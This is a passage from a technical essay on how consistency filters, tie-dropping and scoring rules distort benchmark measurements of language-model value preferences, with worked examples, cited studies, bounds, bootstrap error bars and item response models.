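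The most direct check is to plot the estimate against the strictness of the filter, as in the table for honesty and loyalty. This needs no new data. With five presentations per item, the researcher can apply a two-way filter to every pair of presentations and pool the results, then do the same for every set of three and four. The plot should also show the number of surviving items. With only 19 left, as in the example, the share for honesty has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

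If every item leans the same way and answers are independent, the line moves steadily away from 50% as the filter gets stricter. A line that turns back or crosses 50% by more than chance would explain suggests that some items lean strongly the other way, and the researcher should find out what those items have in common. The line can also stay flat when the filter exaggerates preferences in opposite directions and they cancel out. Drawing a separate line for each topic or value pair would reveal this. For a ranking, the researcher can draw one line per value. If two lines cross, the order of those values depends on the filter.

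## How filtering distorts comparisons between models

Two models with identical preferences can get different scores after filtering if the order of the options sways one more than the other. The filter removes more items from the model with the larger position bias, leaving those on which its preferences are strongest. A reader who sees only the filtered scores would conclude that the models have different values.

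### Same preferences, different scores

Suppose a benchmark sets honesty against care. As before, θ is a model's preference for honesty on an item, and *b* is its position bias towards the first option. Across items, θ follows a normal distribution with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1, so the model prefers honesty on 62% of them. If its answers contain no randomness, it picks honesty in both orders when θ is above *b*, picks care in both orders when θ is below −*b*, and otherwise picks the first option each time. The share of consistent items that favour honesty is

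$$\frac{\Phi(0.3-b)}{\Phi(0.3-b)+\Phi(-0.3-b)}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the denominator is the retention rate.

| Position bias *b* | Items kept | Honesty, kept items only | Honesty, unstable items counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| 1 | 34% | 71% | 57% |
| 2 | 6% | 81% | 52% |

The rows could describe three models that prefer the same option on every item. After filtering, the model with the most position bias appears to have the strongest preference for honesty, but if unstable items count as half, it appears to have the weakest. When two models have equal position bias and differ in their average preference, both scoring rules put them in the same order. If the two rules rank models differently, position bias is a likely reason.

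The filter can also reverse a real difference. Suppose another model has a mean preference of 0.5 and no position bias. It prefers honesty on 69% of items, compared with 62% for the models in the table. Filtering leaves its score unchanged because it has no position bias, but raises the score of the model with *b* = 1 from 62% to 71%.

If preferences follow a normal curve, a researcher can estimate the mean preference and the position bias from the answers. With *b* = 1, the model picks honesty twice on 24.2% of all items and care twice on 9.7%. These shares correspond to −0.7 and −1.3 on the standard normal curve. Half the difference between these values is the mean preference, 0.3, and half their sum, with the sign reversed, is the position bias, 1. The calculation depends on the shape of the curve and on every item having the same position bias. With *b* = 2, it would also rest on only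 6% of the items.

Current models differ enough in consistency for filtering to distort comparisons between them. In the main conditions of *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, models chose which of two patients to treat first. When the patients' records were unaltered, GPT-5.6 Terra changed its choice when the patients' order changed on 9.6% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on 41.1%. Keeping only consistent answers would have left 90% of the pairs for GPT-5.6 Terra and 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

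Consistency may also rise with capability. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer non-transitive cycles. Cycles differ from order effects, but if both decline together, filtering will exaggerate the preferences of older models more than those of newer ones. Filtering could then hide a real strengthening of preferences between generations, as in the example where it makes a 69% preference look weaker than a 62% one.

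### One set of items for every model

A researcher can instead score all models on the same items, keeping only those that every model answered consistently. In the example, the models with *b* = 0 and *b* = 1 would then be scored on the same 34% of the items, and both would score 71%. The comparison is correct, because the models have the same preferences. But 71% still overstates how often they prefer honesty on the full benchmark, which is 62% of the time for both.

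A model's score also depends on which other models are in the study. If the researcher adds the model with *b* = 2, the common set shrinks to 6% of the items and all three models score 81%. The original two models' scores rise from 71% to 81% without either model answering a new question.

In this example, the same items are close for all the models, so the common set is as large as the set for the least consistent model. The common set shrinks much faster when models are inconsistent on different items. If each of ten models answered 80% of the items consistently and their failures were unrelated, only 11% of the items would remain.

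In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten models 53 questions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each. They scored how close each model's most frequent answers came to the answers of 50,116 survey respondents, on a scale from 0 to 1. To deal with refusals when comparing models, they used a common set of questions, which excluded the eight that at least one model never answered.

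| Model | Questions answered | Score on those questions | Score on the common set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 0.695 | 0.699 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52 | 0.705 | 0.703 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51 | 0.609 | 0.591 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning effort | 53 | 0.614 | 0.584 |

Filtering widened the gap between Sonnet and the Mistral model from 0.081 to 0.115, although neither model's answers had changed. It removed only one of Sonnet's questions, but eight of Mistral's, on which Mistral had matched people fairly well. GPT-5.2 moved from ninth place to seventh, and the top six models kept their places. Opus's score barely changed even though filtering removed seven of its questions, so no single correction would convert between filtered and unfiltered scores.

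A common set limited to questions that every model answered consistently would have been far smaller, at most eight of the 53, because DeepSeek V4 gave the same answer all 20 times on only 15% of the questions it answered. Opus 4.6 did so on 77%. The questions use numerical scales, which makes exact repetition harder than with two options. Wightman and colleagues instead kept each model's majority answer, and they report that their results held up in further analyses that accounted for the variation.

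Common sets can also leave out the items on which models differ. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that eight models were unanimous on 53 of 119 positions, meaning that all eight always endorsed the position or all eight always rejected it. These 53 would all pass a filter that requires every model to answer consistently when asked repeatedly, but the models don't differ on any of them. Positions on which models take firm and opposite sides would pass too. But one model close to indifference is enough to remove an item, even if all the others have a clear preference.

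Suppose one model firmly prefers honesty on all 100 items of a benchmark, while another firmly prefers it on 50 and is indifferent on the rest. Over all items, they choose honesty 100% and 75% of the time. If the filter keeps only items on which each model gives the same answer in five independent presentations, the 50 shared items remain, along with about three that the second model answers consistently by chance. The scores on the remaining items are 100% and 97%, so filtering shrinks the difference from 25 percentage points to about 3.

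*Worldviews in Large Language Models* also uses a test that doesn't require discarding unstable answers. It compares how much scores on an 18-item questionnaire vary between models with how much they vary between ten runs of the same model. A gap between two models is weak evidence of a real difference if repeated runs of one model vary just as much. The test accounts for random noise, but it can detect position bias only if the runs also vary the order of the options.

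### Excluding "equal" and "depends"

Dropping neutral answers is a related filter. It also lets each model's responses determine which comparisons count, though it doesn't test whether a model's answers stay the same when the order changes. Mahajan and colleagues used it in the study described earlier, which examined whether models act on the values they state and in which Llama 3.1 405B's correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

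Mahajan and colleagues asked each model 1,200 abstract questions, covering all 240 ordered pairs of 16 values in five wordings. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the replies into a choice of one value, a choice of the other, "equal preference" or "depends". The team ranked the values by their win rates among replies that chose a value. They excluded the neutral replies because so many ties would have made a full ranking impossible, and because survey researchers have also treated such answers as uninformative.

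Each value appears in 150 of the 1,200 questions. A model that gives neutral answers half the time has about 75 decisive comparisons per value, while one that does so 98% of the time has about three. The models differed widely in how often they gave neutral answers, so their rankings are based on very different amounts of evidence. When Mahajan and colleagues compared the protocols, they left out models that gave neutral answers more than 99% of the time.

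They also asked whether more capable models make choices that more closely match their stated values. They used the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Where models could answer neutrally | Correlation between capability and the match | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | −0.2 | 0.47 |
| Abstract questions only | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Abstract questions and dilemmas | −0.04 | 0.88 |

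A researcher who used only the protocol in the middle row would report that more capable models act more consistently on their stated values, but would find no clear relationship with either of the other protocols. The 0.58 is a rank correlation, and it is imprecise because there are only 16 models. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. The ordinary correlation, which uses the sizes of the scores, is 0.42 with a p-value of 0.11.

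Mahajan and colleagues think the neutral options filter out weak signals. If a model has no real preference between two values, forcing it to choose adds noise to its stated ranking. Without that noise, the ranking reflects the strong priorities that also show up in the dilemmas.

The improvement could also come from selection. Excluding neutral answers leaves each model with the pairs of values that are easiest to rank. A ranking built from these pairs may match the dilemmas better even if the excluded pairs contained real but mild preferences. Models also differ in how many and which pairs they leave undecided. The correlation of 0.58 could therefore partly reflect the way capable models use the neutral options.

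Both explanations predict the rise from 0.2 to 0.7, so the rise isn't evidence for one over the other. The forced answers to the excluded pairs could provide that evidence. For example, if a model called privacy and creativity equal, researchers could test whether its forced choice between them predicts what it does in dilemmas where they conflict. Predictions no better than chance would support the view that the excluded answers were noise, while better predictions would mean that the exclusion discarded real preferences.

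A researcher should also rebuild the forced-choice ranking from only the pairs that the model later answered decisively. If the correlation stays near 0.2, the new wording of the questions caused the improvement, but if it rises to 0.7, the exclusion did. To check the link with capability, the researcher should rank the values of all 16 models using the same pairs, or equal numbers of decisive answers, and see whether the figure of 0.58 still holds. Mahajan and colleagues have published their data and code, so most of this should be possible without new experiments.

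Another experiment by Mahajan and colleagues gives a little reason for caution about the stated rankings. They put each model's ranking into its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and told the model to follow that order strictly in the dilemmas. The models' choices often matched their rankings less closely as a result, and this happened consistently for Claude models. This is weak evidence against the rankings, because the long instruction may have interfered with the models' decisions. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that researchers should model neutral answers explicitly instead of discarding them.

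### Before and after training or a new prompt

Researchers also compare a model with itself, before and after further training or under two different prompts. If the change affects how consistently the model answers, it also affects which items pass a filter applied afterwards. In the normal example, suppose training reduces position bias from 2 to 1 without changing any preferences. The filtered share for honesty falls from 81% to 71%, as if training had made the model value honesty less.

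Small changes to a prompt can alter how consistently a model answers. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) had a Qwen model pick the best of several images for each of 300 prompts. When the model had to return only its choice, without ranking the other images, its choice changed with the order of the images on 54.0% of prompts. In a separate variant that labeled the images with arbitrary two-character codes instead of letters, its choice changed on 62.7%. A filter for consistency would have kept 46% of the prompts in the first variant and 37% in the second.

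Training can disrupt how a model answers without changing its factual recall. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained Llama and Gemma models further on true statements about capital cities. The models still answered every direct question about the capitals correctly, but they failed most tests that required them to write out a choice between A and B. Training doesn't always have such effects. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared a small model prompted to answer as a member of a demographic group with versions fine-tuned for the same purpose. Order effects were large in both and did not differ systematically.

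Social scientists call this problem *conditioning on a post-treatment variable*. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain it with an imaginary civics class meant to raise voter turnout. Suppose researchers measure political interest after the class and compare only students whose interest is low. The class will already have raised the interest of the students who were easiest to engage, so those who took it and still have low interest are an unusual group. They may vote less than uninterested students who never took the class, which would make a useful class look harmful. The bias can have any direction or size. Of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, 46.7% conditioned on something the treatment could have affected.

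A consistency filter most closely resembles the common practice of dropping experimental participants who fail a *manipulation check*, which tests after the treatment whether they took in what it told them. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) proved in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* that this practice can bias the estimated effect even when the same share of people fails in every group, because different kinds of people may fail in each group.

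Their counterexample works for items too. Suppose training changes none of a model's preferences, and a benchmark has equal numbers of three kinds of item:

| Model's preference, before and after | Consistent before training | Consistent after training |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | No | Yes |
| Care | Yes | No |
| Care | Yes | Yes |

The filter keeps two-thirds of the items both before and after training. The model favours care on all of the kept items before training, and honesty on half of the kept items afterwards. The filtered score for honesty therefore rises from 0% to 50% although no preference has changed, and comparing retention rates would not reveal the problem because they are equal.

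Aronow and colleagues found a similar pattern among people when they repeated a survey experiment on the use of nuclear weapons. In two of its conditions, similar shares of participants failed the check (6.4% and 7.5%), but women made up 24.9% of those who failed in one condition and 63.7% in the other. Dropping everyone who failed also weakened the experiment's main finding. Many participants who had read that conventional weapons were moderately less effective than nuclear ones took the difference to be large, and so failed the check.

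In such experiments, each person receives only one treatment, so nobody knows who would have passed under both. Researchers can only bound the effect for that group, and in the nuclear weapons study the bounds were too wide to be informative. With language models, a researcher can test every item on both versions and see which items pass in both. Keeping only those items ensures that the versions are compared on the same items, but it can hide the effect of the training.

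Suppose position bias stays at 1 and training raises the preference for honesty by 0.2 on every item, so the mean rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

| Scoring rule | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of items that favour honesty | 62% | 69% | +7 |
| Unstable items counted as half | 57% | 62% | +5 |
| Separate filter for each version | 71% | 82% | +11 |
| Only items consistent in both versions | 78% | 78% | 0 |

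An item would have to move from below −1 to above 1 to change sides and still pass the filter both times. A shift of 0.2 is too small for that, so the common set shows no effect. The only items that training switches from care to honesty are close calls, which the filter removes.

Something similar happens in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*. The study changed fields such as a patient's neighbourhood to the values they would have if the patient belonged to another group, and measured how often the model then chose that patient. As described earlier, one group setting produced more order-dependent answers than the other. The study's design copes with this by showing every pair of patients in both orders under both settings. If *Z* is 1 when the model chooses the patient in question and 0 otherwise, the effect for a pair is

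$$\frac{Z_{1,\text{first}}+Z_{1,\text{second}}}{2}-\frac{Z_{0,\text{first}}+Z_{0,\text{second}}}{2}$$

where the number gives the group setting and the word gives the patient's place in the prompt. A preference for the first place that adds to one order and subtracts the same amount from the other cancels within each setting, even if it is stronger in one of them. No pair drops out because its answers disagree. The result is a fair estimate of how much the change of fields alters the model's choices, averaged over both orders. It doesn't necessarily measure the change in the underlying preference, which position bias can partly hide. In the tests without worked examples in the prompt, the effect also appeared in each order separately. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it was 20.2 points when the patient came first and 24.2 when the patient came second.

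Most effects shrank when the study kept only pairs with the same answer in both orders under both settings. In one condition with worked examples, DeepSeek's effect fell from 24.2 points to 2.7. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, giving the fields social names instead of biomarker names lowered the effect by 16.2 points over all pairs, but by only 3.8 on the 52 of 99 pairs that were consistent under both sets of names. DeepSeek's figure for the same comparison rose slightly, from 6.6 to 6.9.

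When the study varied how informative the fields actually were about a patient's risk, several models did not change any of their choices between levels on the pairs that passed the filter, just as the common set in the normal example shows no change. The study suggests that the filter may remove the pairs where part of the effect occurs.

Keeping every answer has a cost too. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, show that an average over all participants understates a treatment's effect on those who paid attention, under two assumptions. The treatment must have no average effect on people who would not pay attention under either condition, and it must never make anyone less attentive. Then

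$$\text{effect among the attentive}=\frac{\text{effect among everyone}}{\text{share who are attentive}}$$

Attention checks measure the share of attentive people imperfectly, because some inattentive people pass by luck and some attentive people fail by mistake, so Nakamura and Imai estimate the share from three checks. Their method requires that the checks' errors be unrelated among treated people with the same attentiveness and background.

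They applied the method to an experiment in which 376 people read about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally. Some read an article that stressed public safety, others one that stressed free speech. The safety article lowered support for allowing the rally by 35.9 points among all participants and by 39.7 among those who passed all four attention checks. Using the method, they estimated a drop of 47.9 points among attentive participants, which implies that about three-quarters were attentive. The intervals around these estimates overlap, but in their simulations, keeping everyone and keeping only those who passed every check both produced bias.

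The parallel for models is the half-score row in the table, where position bias dilutes the change from 7 points to 5, much as inattentive readers dilute the effect of an article. But the correction for inattentive readers doesn't directly apply to models. Dividing the 5-point change by the 38% of items that pass after training would give 13 points, well above the true 7, because training shifted preferences on the unstable items just as much as on the others. An article may well have no effect on an inattentive reader, but training often has the most room to change a model's choices when they are close calls.

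Aronow and colleagues do not object to checks made before treatment. The equivalent for a model is to select items using the original model's answers, then score both the original and trained models on all of those items, whether or not the new answers are consistent. The original model also needs to answer the items again. The answers used for selection exaggerate its preferences, so reusing them would make its preferences seem to weaken after training even if they had not changed. Even with fresh answers, the result covers only items on which the original model tended to be consistent, and training is less likely to change its choices on those than on items where it was nearly indifferent.

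## Scoring every question: ties, bounds and error bars

Keeping every item avoids these selection problems, but the researcher then has to decide how to score the unstable ones.

### Half votes, zeros and strict credit

In the ten-item example, the model picks honesty twice on five items (*x* = 0.5), picks preventing harm twice on one (*y* = 0.1) and switches on four (*u* = 0.4).

| Rule for a switch | Formula | Score for honesty | What the score estimates |
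|---|---|---|---|
| Half a vote to each side | *x* + *u*/2 | 70% | Average probability of picking honesty, over both orders |
| Zero, on a scale from −1 to 1 | *x* − *y* | 0.4 | The same quantity on another scale |
| Credit only if honesty wins in both orders | *x* | 50% | Share of items on which the model picks honesty whatever the order |

The first two rules are equivalent, since *x* − *y* is twice the half-vote score minus one. Neither requires an assumption about why the model switched if the goal is to estimate the average probability. A researcher who wants the preference with position bias removed has to assume that the model was indifferent on the four unstable items.

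Strict credit suits claims that should hold in either order. In *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, Ji (2026) edited the weights of small models to change how they weighed keeping a promise against helping more people. Ji counted a case as a success only if the edited model chose the larger group in both orders, but also defined a half-vote score. Strict credit works poorly for comparing values between models because the strict scores for the two sides add up to the retention rate instead of 100%. A model with more position bias tends to score lower on both sides.

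Ji's experiment also contains some exact ties. One edited model scores each option by the number of people it helps, plus 2.5 for an ordinary promise or 4.5 for a formal pledge. When a pledge competed with a promise that helped two more people, the scores were equal and the option that came first won. These ties produced 36 failures of order consistency. Giving each option half a vote is right for these cases, but a consistency filter would delete them. In an ordinary language model, we can't see such scores to confirm a tie.

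In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) applied the zero rule to 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings, tested on 5,144 situations from four question sets. Each model wrote its own answer to a situation and later chose between that answer and alternatives written in advance, with the options shown in both orders. A comparison scored +1 if the model chose its own answer both times, −1 if it chose the alternative both times and 0 if it switched. The average included the zeros. If software could not extract a choice from either reply, the comparison counted as missing, because a missing answer is not evidence of a tie.

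Chetvergov and colleagues could estimate this preference for 24 configurations, and 17 met all their reporting criteria. All 17 preferred their own answers, with scores from 0.51 to 0.93 and a median of 0.79.

Readers can't tell from a score of 0.79 how often a model switched. One model could get that score by consistently choosing its own answer in 79% of comparisons and switching in the rest, and another by choosing its own in 89.5% and the alternative in 10.5% without ever switching. If only consistent answers were kept, the first model would score 100% and the second 89.5%. Publishing *x*, *y* and *u* separately would let readers calculate every score in the table above, as well as the filtered one.

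### What dropping the ties changes

Human votes show how much the scoring rule can matter. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) reanalysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of two models and can declare a tie. For each pair of models, the *margin* is how far one model's share of the vote is from one half. Lee compared the 10th-percentile margin, which nine-tenths of the pairs exceed, under three scoring rules.

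| Treatment of ties | 10th-percentile margin |
|---|---|
| Drop | 0.133 |
| Half a vote each | 0.105 |
| Count against one fixed model in each pair | 0.093 |

The number of votes needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of the margin, so going from the first rule to the last roughly doubles it. The exact values are uncertain. In Lee's main results, the same percentile is 0.082 with ties dropped (95% interval 0.057 to 0.186), and Lee does not explain the gap between 0.082 and 0.133.

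Dropping ties divides each pair's half-vote margin by the share of votes that remain, just as the two-presentation filter divides a model's lean by the retention rate. The median tie rate was 21.1% among pairs with margins of at most 0.1, compared with 11.4% over all pairs, so dropping ties inflates the smallest margins the most in relative terms. Lee dropped ties in the main analysis to show that even in the best case, many comparisons need more votes than researchers collect. In a study that claims a model has strong preferences, dropping ties favours the claim.

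When language models are the judges, dropping inconsistent votes also changes how much each judge counts. In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) had 20 models judge one another's replies to 100 interpersonal dilemmas. Each judge compared every reply with one from a reference model, in both orders and without a tie option. Zhao and colleagues counted conflicting verdicts as ties instead of dropping them, because dropping them would give less influence to judges that often contradict themselves. Claude 3 Opus was consistent on 74.6% of its comparisons and Qwen1.5-32B on 23.5%, so a filter would have given Opus about three times as many votes as Qwen.

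They acknowledge the opposing argument that such judges should have less influence because inconsistency is often a sign of a noisy or arbitrary verdict, so they also report results for consistent votes only. The models are from 2024, but the comparison is unusually complete.

| Average over the 20 judges | All votes | Consistent votes only |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between a judge's highest and lowest scores | 56 points | 82 points |
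| Disagreement with the majority (1 − Cohen's kappa) | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Share of score variation explained by reply length | 50% | 32% |
| Extra score a judge gives its own replies | 3 points | 7 points |

The gap widened because filtering normally exaggerates gaps. The smaller effect of length is weak evidence for the filter, because it mostly comes from a few models that wrote very short replies. Among models whose replies averaged over 200 words, the share explained by length only fell from 16% to 14%. Filtering also barely helped the full council tell models apart. The share of model pairs whose confidence intervals didn't overlap rose from about 91% to 92%. The gain was probably small because filtering spread the scores out but left only about half as many votes.

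The way ties are scored can affect rankings much less than margins. Seymour, Sirl and colleagues (2020), in *The Bayesian Spatial Bradley-Terry Model*, asked 224 residents of Dar es Salaam which of two city districts was more affluent, and 14.6% of their 75,078 comparisons were ties. The researchers picked a random winner for each tie, then tried counting each tie as half a win for both districts, and also tried dropping the ties. The rankings of the 452 districts hardly changed, with correlations above 0.99, but dropping the ties made the richest and poorest districts look more extreme. Rankings may not be as stable for language models, some of which switch their answers on 40% or more of comparisons.

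### Giving ties their own parameter

The *Davidson model*, published in 1970, extends the Bradley–Terry model by making a tie a third possible result. With strengths γ as before and a new parameter ν,

$$P(i\text{ wins})=\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j+\nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j+\nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}}$$

If ν is 0, ties never happen and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. If ν is 1, two equally strong options tie a third of the time. Ties become rarer as the strengths move apart.

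The extra parameter does not remove the filter's exaggeration. In the ten-item example, five wins, one loss and four ties give a strength ratio of 5 to 1 and a ν of about 1.8. When ties are excluded, honesty's predicted win rate is 5 out of 6, or 83%, which is the same as the filtered score. When the data cover many values, ties do affect the strengths, because two values that often tie must have similar strengths.

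For two answers in swapped orders, the position-bias model used earlier shows how to correct the result. With preference θ and position bias *b*, honesty twice, harm twice and a switch occur in the proportions

$$e^{2\theta}\;:\;1\;:\;e^{\theta}\left(e^{b}+e^{-b}\right)$$

This is the Davidson model with a strength ratio of e²ᶿ and ν equal to eᵇ + e⁻ᵇ. The logarithm of the strength ratio is therefore twice the preference, so the researcher should halve it. In the example with a 60% preference and *b* = 1.5, a Davidson fit gives a ratio of 2.25, or 69%, and a ν of 4.7. The square root of 2.25 is 1.5, which corresponds to the original 60%, and ν gives the position bias.

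The correction assumes that the answers are independent and that all items for a pair of values have the same θ and *b*. Under those conditions, ν can't be below 2. An estimate clearly below 2 in a large sample suggests that the items differ in strength or that the answers are correlated. An item response model is then a better choice, since it lets items differ.

Tie models don't always fit better than simple rules. In *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, Wainer (2022) compared the two on contests between machine-learning algorithms, where one algorithm beats another on a data set if it is clearly more accurate. In the largest test, with 16 algorithms and 132 data sets, Wainer checked how many observed results fell inside each fitted model's 90% intervals.

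| Treatment of ties | Results inside the 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| A full win for both sides | 95% |
| Half a win each | 92% |
| Drop | 85% |
| Davidson model | 38% |

Wainer calls the Davidson result unexpected, and part of it may have a technical cause. The paper labels its formula for a win as the probability "given no tie", although ties are in the denominator. A program that followed the label would predict too few wins. The Davidson model also had a harder task because it had to predict ties. But a real misfit is plausible, since a model with a single ν assumes that closeness in strength is the only reason some pairs tie more often than others. That assumption fails if a language model switches its answers on certain items because it misreads a negation. Researchers should check whether a fitted tie model reproduces the switch rate for each pair of values before they rely on the strengths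 it estimates.

### Bounds that don't guess

A researcher may want to know the share of items on which a model would favour X without position bias. Half votes don't answer that, because they treat every unstable item as an even split. *Worst-case bounds*, an approach associated with the economist Charles Manski, give the range of shares consistent with the data, without guessing about the unstable items. The researcher counts all of those items for Y to get the lowest possible share, then all of them for X to get the highest.

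The model in the previous section with a position bias of 1 picks X in both orders on 24% of items, picks Y in both orders on 10%, and switches on 66%. The share of items on which it favours X must therefore lie between 24% and 90%. The width of this range always equals the share of unstable items. This assumes that the stable answers show which way the model leans, which isn't certain when answers vary by chance.

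A range from 24% to 90% is too wide for most purposes, but assumptions about the unstable items can narrow it:

- If they favour X at least as often as Y, the lower bound rises to 57%.
- If they favour X no more often than the stable items do (71%), the upper bound falls to 71%.

With both assumptions, the true share lies between the half-vote score and the filtered score. In this example it is 62%. Assuming that preferences follow a bell curve would give that single figure instead of a range, but that is a much stronger assumption.

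The two milder assumptions are reasonable if close calls lean the same way as clear ones, only less strongly. They fail in the earlier example of honesty against loyalty, where the strictest filter kept mostly items that favoured loyalty, and nearly all the items it removed favoured honesty. Collecting more evidence is a safer way to narrow the range. If answer probabilities or extra samples show which way the model leans on half of the unstable items, the range shrinks from 66 points to 33.

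Bounds are also useful for comparing models. The earlier model without position bias favours honesty on 69% of items, which falls inside the biased model's range even after both assumptions narrow it to 57–71%. The answers therefore don't show which model favours honesty more often, although the filtered and half-vote scores each suggest a clear order.

The same method works for missing answers, and it can show that a result is robust. Chetvergov and colleagues' reporting criteria required usable answers for at least 80% of the comparisons in every question set. The lowest score among the 17 configurations was 0.51. If a fifth of that model's comparisons were missing, the most these criteria allow, and it would have rejected its own answer in all of them, its score would be 0.8 × 0.51 − 0.2, or about 0.21, which still favours its own answers.

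### Error bars

A narrow error bar around a filtered score is not evidence that the score is right. Suppose a model sees every item twice and independently picks honesty with probability 0.6 each time. The table shows the expected 95% intervals from the consistently answered items and from all the answers.

| Items | Surviving items only | All answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57% to 82% | 53% to 67% |
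| 1,000 | 65% to 73% | 58% to 62% |
| 10,000 | 68% to 70% | 59% to 61% |

With 100 items, the interval computed from the surviving items includes the true value of 60%, mainly because the interval is so wide. It excludes 60% when there are 1,000 items or more.

Keeping every answer removes this bias, but the error bars can still be too narrow if the researcher treats answers to the same item as independent. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items with 20 presentations each, and the model picks honesty 90% of the time on half the items and 30% of the time on the rest. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The correct formula for *n* items with *m* presentations each is

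$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{m}\right)$$

where the first variance is between items and the second is between answers to the same item. Here they are 0.09 and 0.15, so the standard error is 3.1 points. Doubling the number of presentations would barely change it, while doubling the number of items would reduce it to 2.2. This applies if the 100 items stand for a larger population of dilemmas. For a claim about these items alone, only the variance within items matters, and the standard error is 0.9 points.

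A researcher needs several answers per item to separate the variance within items from the variance between them. Lee estimated the variance within prompts as 0.000 for Chatbot Arena and 0.015 for MT-Bench, a benchmark with repeated judgments of the same questions. The Arena figure is so low because over 99.9% of the prompts had only one vote for a given pair of models, so all the variation appeared as variation between prompts. For the same reason, allowing for correlation within prompts left Lee's standard errors almost unchanged, which would not happen in a value study with 20 answers per item.

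A *bootstrap* handles repeated answers without a formula. The researcher draws a new sample of items from the original set, with replacement, and keeps all the answers to each item together. The spread of the scores over thousands of draws gives the error bar. Chetvergov and colleagues used 10,000 draws of whole situations. Drawing whole situations matters here because one situation in their smallest set produces ten pairs of alternatives, each in two orders. They also weighted the four question sets equally so that the largest, with 3,000 situations, didn't dominate the smallest, with 104.

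Drawing new items doesn't account for error from wording that all the items share. If a study uses the same six prompt instructions throughout, as Ceron and colleagues did, those six are a small sample of possible instructions. If the average score varies between instructions with a standard deviation of 5 points, using six adds a standard error of about 2 points (5/√6), however many items the study has. Option order need not add this kind of error, because two options have only two orders and a study can include both.

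A researcher who reports a filtered score should apply the filter again within each bootstrap draw. This makes little difference if the filter tests each item separately and the draws keep each item's answers fixed. It matters when the filter depends on other items or models, as a transitivity filter or a common set does, because a new draw can change which items pass. It also matters when the researcher resamples presentations within each item. For example, an item with four answers for honesty and one against fails a filter that requires five matching answers, but it passes in 33% of draws of five from those answers. Resampling this way captures some of the chance variation in which items pass, but it keeps too many items, because an item with five matching answers passes every time. Bootstrapping also doesn't remove the filter's bias, since every draw repeats it.

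Using a model's answer probabilities instead of single answers or majority votes can reduce noise. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) averaged a judge's probabilities over both orders and entered them into the Bradley–Terry model as fractions of a win. They report that this gives more accurate estimates than counting wins. In the 100-item example with one answer per item, the standard error would be 4.9 points. Knowing the probabilities would lower it to 3.0 if sampling chance caused all the variation within items. The method requires access to the probabilities, and they must reflect real uncertainty. Huang, Teng and colleagues found in their label-shuffling test that the probabilities often don't.

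For rankings, a *hierarchical model* can stabilise estimates based on few comparisons. It assumes that all the strengths come from a common distribution and estimates its spread from the data, which pulls extreme estimates towards the middle. It also gives finite estimates for items that win or lose every comparison, which an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit cannot do. In the first two days of data from Dar es Salaam, five districts lost every comparison. A model that also assumed neighbouring districts were similar cut the average error from 0.523 to 0.267, measured against estimates from the full data. The gain is likely to be smaller in a study of values, because values have no geographical neighbours.

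Wide error bars can make a real preference look like indifference. By Lee's planning rule, detecting a margin of δ with 90% probability takes about 2.63/δ² independent judgments, or about 1,050 for a model that picks honesty 55% of the time. Lee recommends estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and, if the full study would be too expensive, reporting the comparison as underpowered instead of inconclusive.

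Claiming that a model is close to indifferent requires evidence of its own. Wainer treats two algorithms as practically equivalent if the probability that one beats the other is between 45% and 55%, a range Wainer admits is somewhat arbitrary. Wainer then uses the data to calculate how likely it is that the probability falls in this range. In one example with 20 data sets, the estimated probability was 51%, but the chance that the true value lay between 45% and 55% was only 49%.

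## Item response models of preference, position bias and noise

Half votes give every unstable item the same score, regardless of why the answer changed. An *item response model* instead treats each answer as depending on a trait of the respondent and properties of the item. Psychologists developed these models for exams and attitude surveys. By adding a term for position, researchers can estimate a language model's preference and its position bias together, from all of its answers.

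### One equation for preference and position

Suppose language model *j* must choose between honesty and care on item *i*. If *P* is the probability that it chooses honesty, then

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=a_i(\theta_j-d_i)\pm b_j$$

with a plus sign when honesty comes first and a minus sign when it comes second.

- θ is the model's general leaning towards honesty over care.
- *d* is the leaning at which the item becomes an even choice. It is high for a lie that keeps a drug available to dying children, and low for a lie that spares a colleague embarrassment.
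- *a* is how strongly the choice on this item depends on the leaning. It is near zero if models mostly misread the item.
- *b* is the model's pull towards the first slot. A negative value means a pull towards the second.

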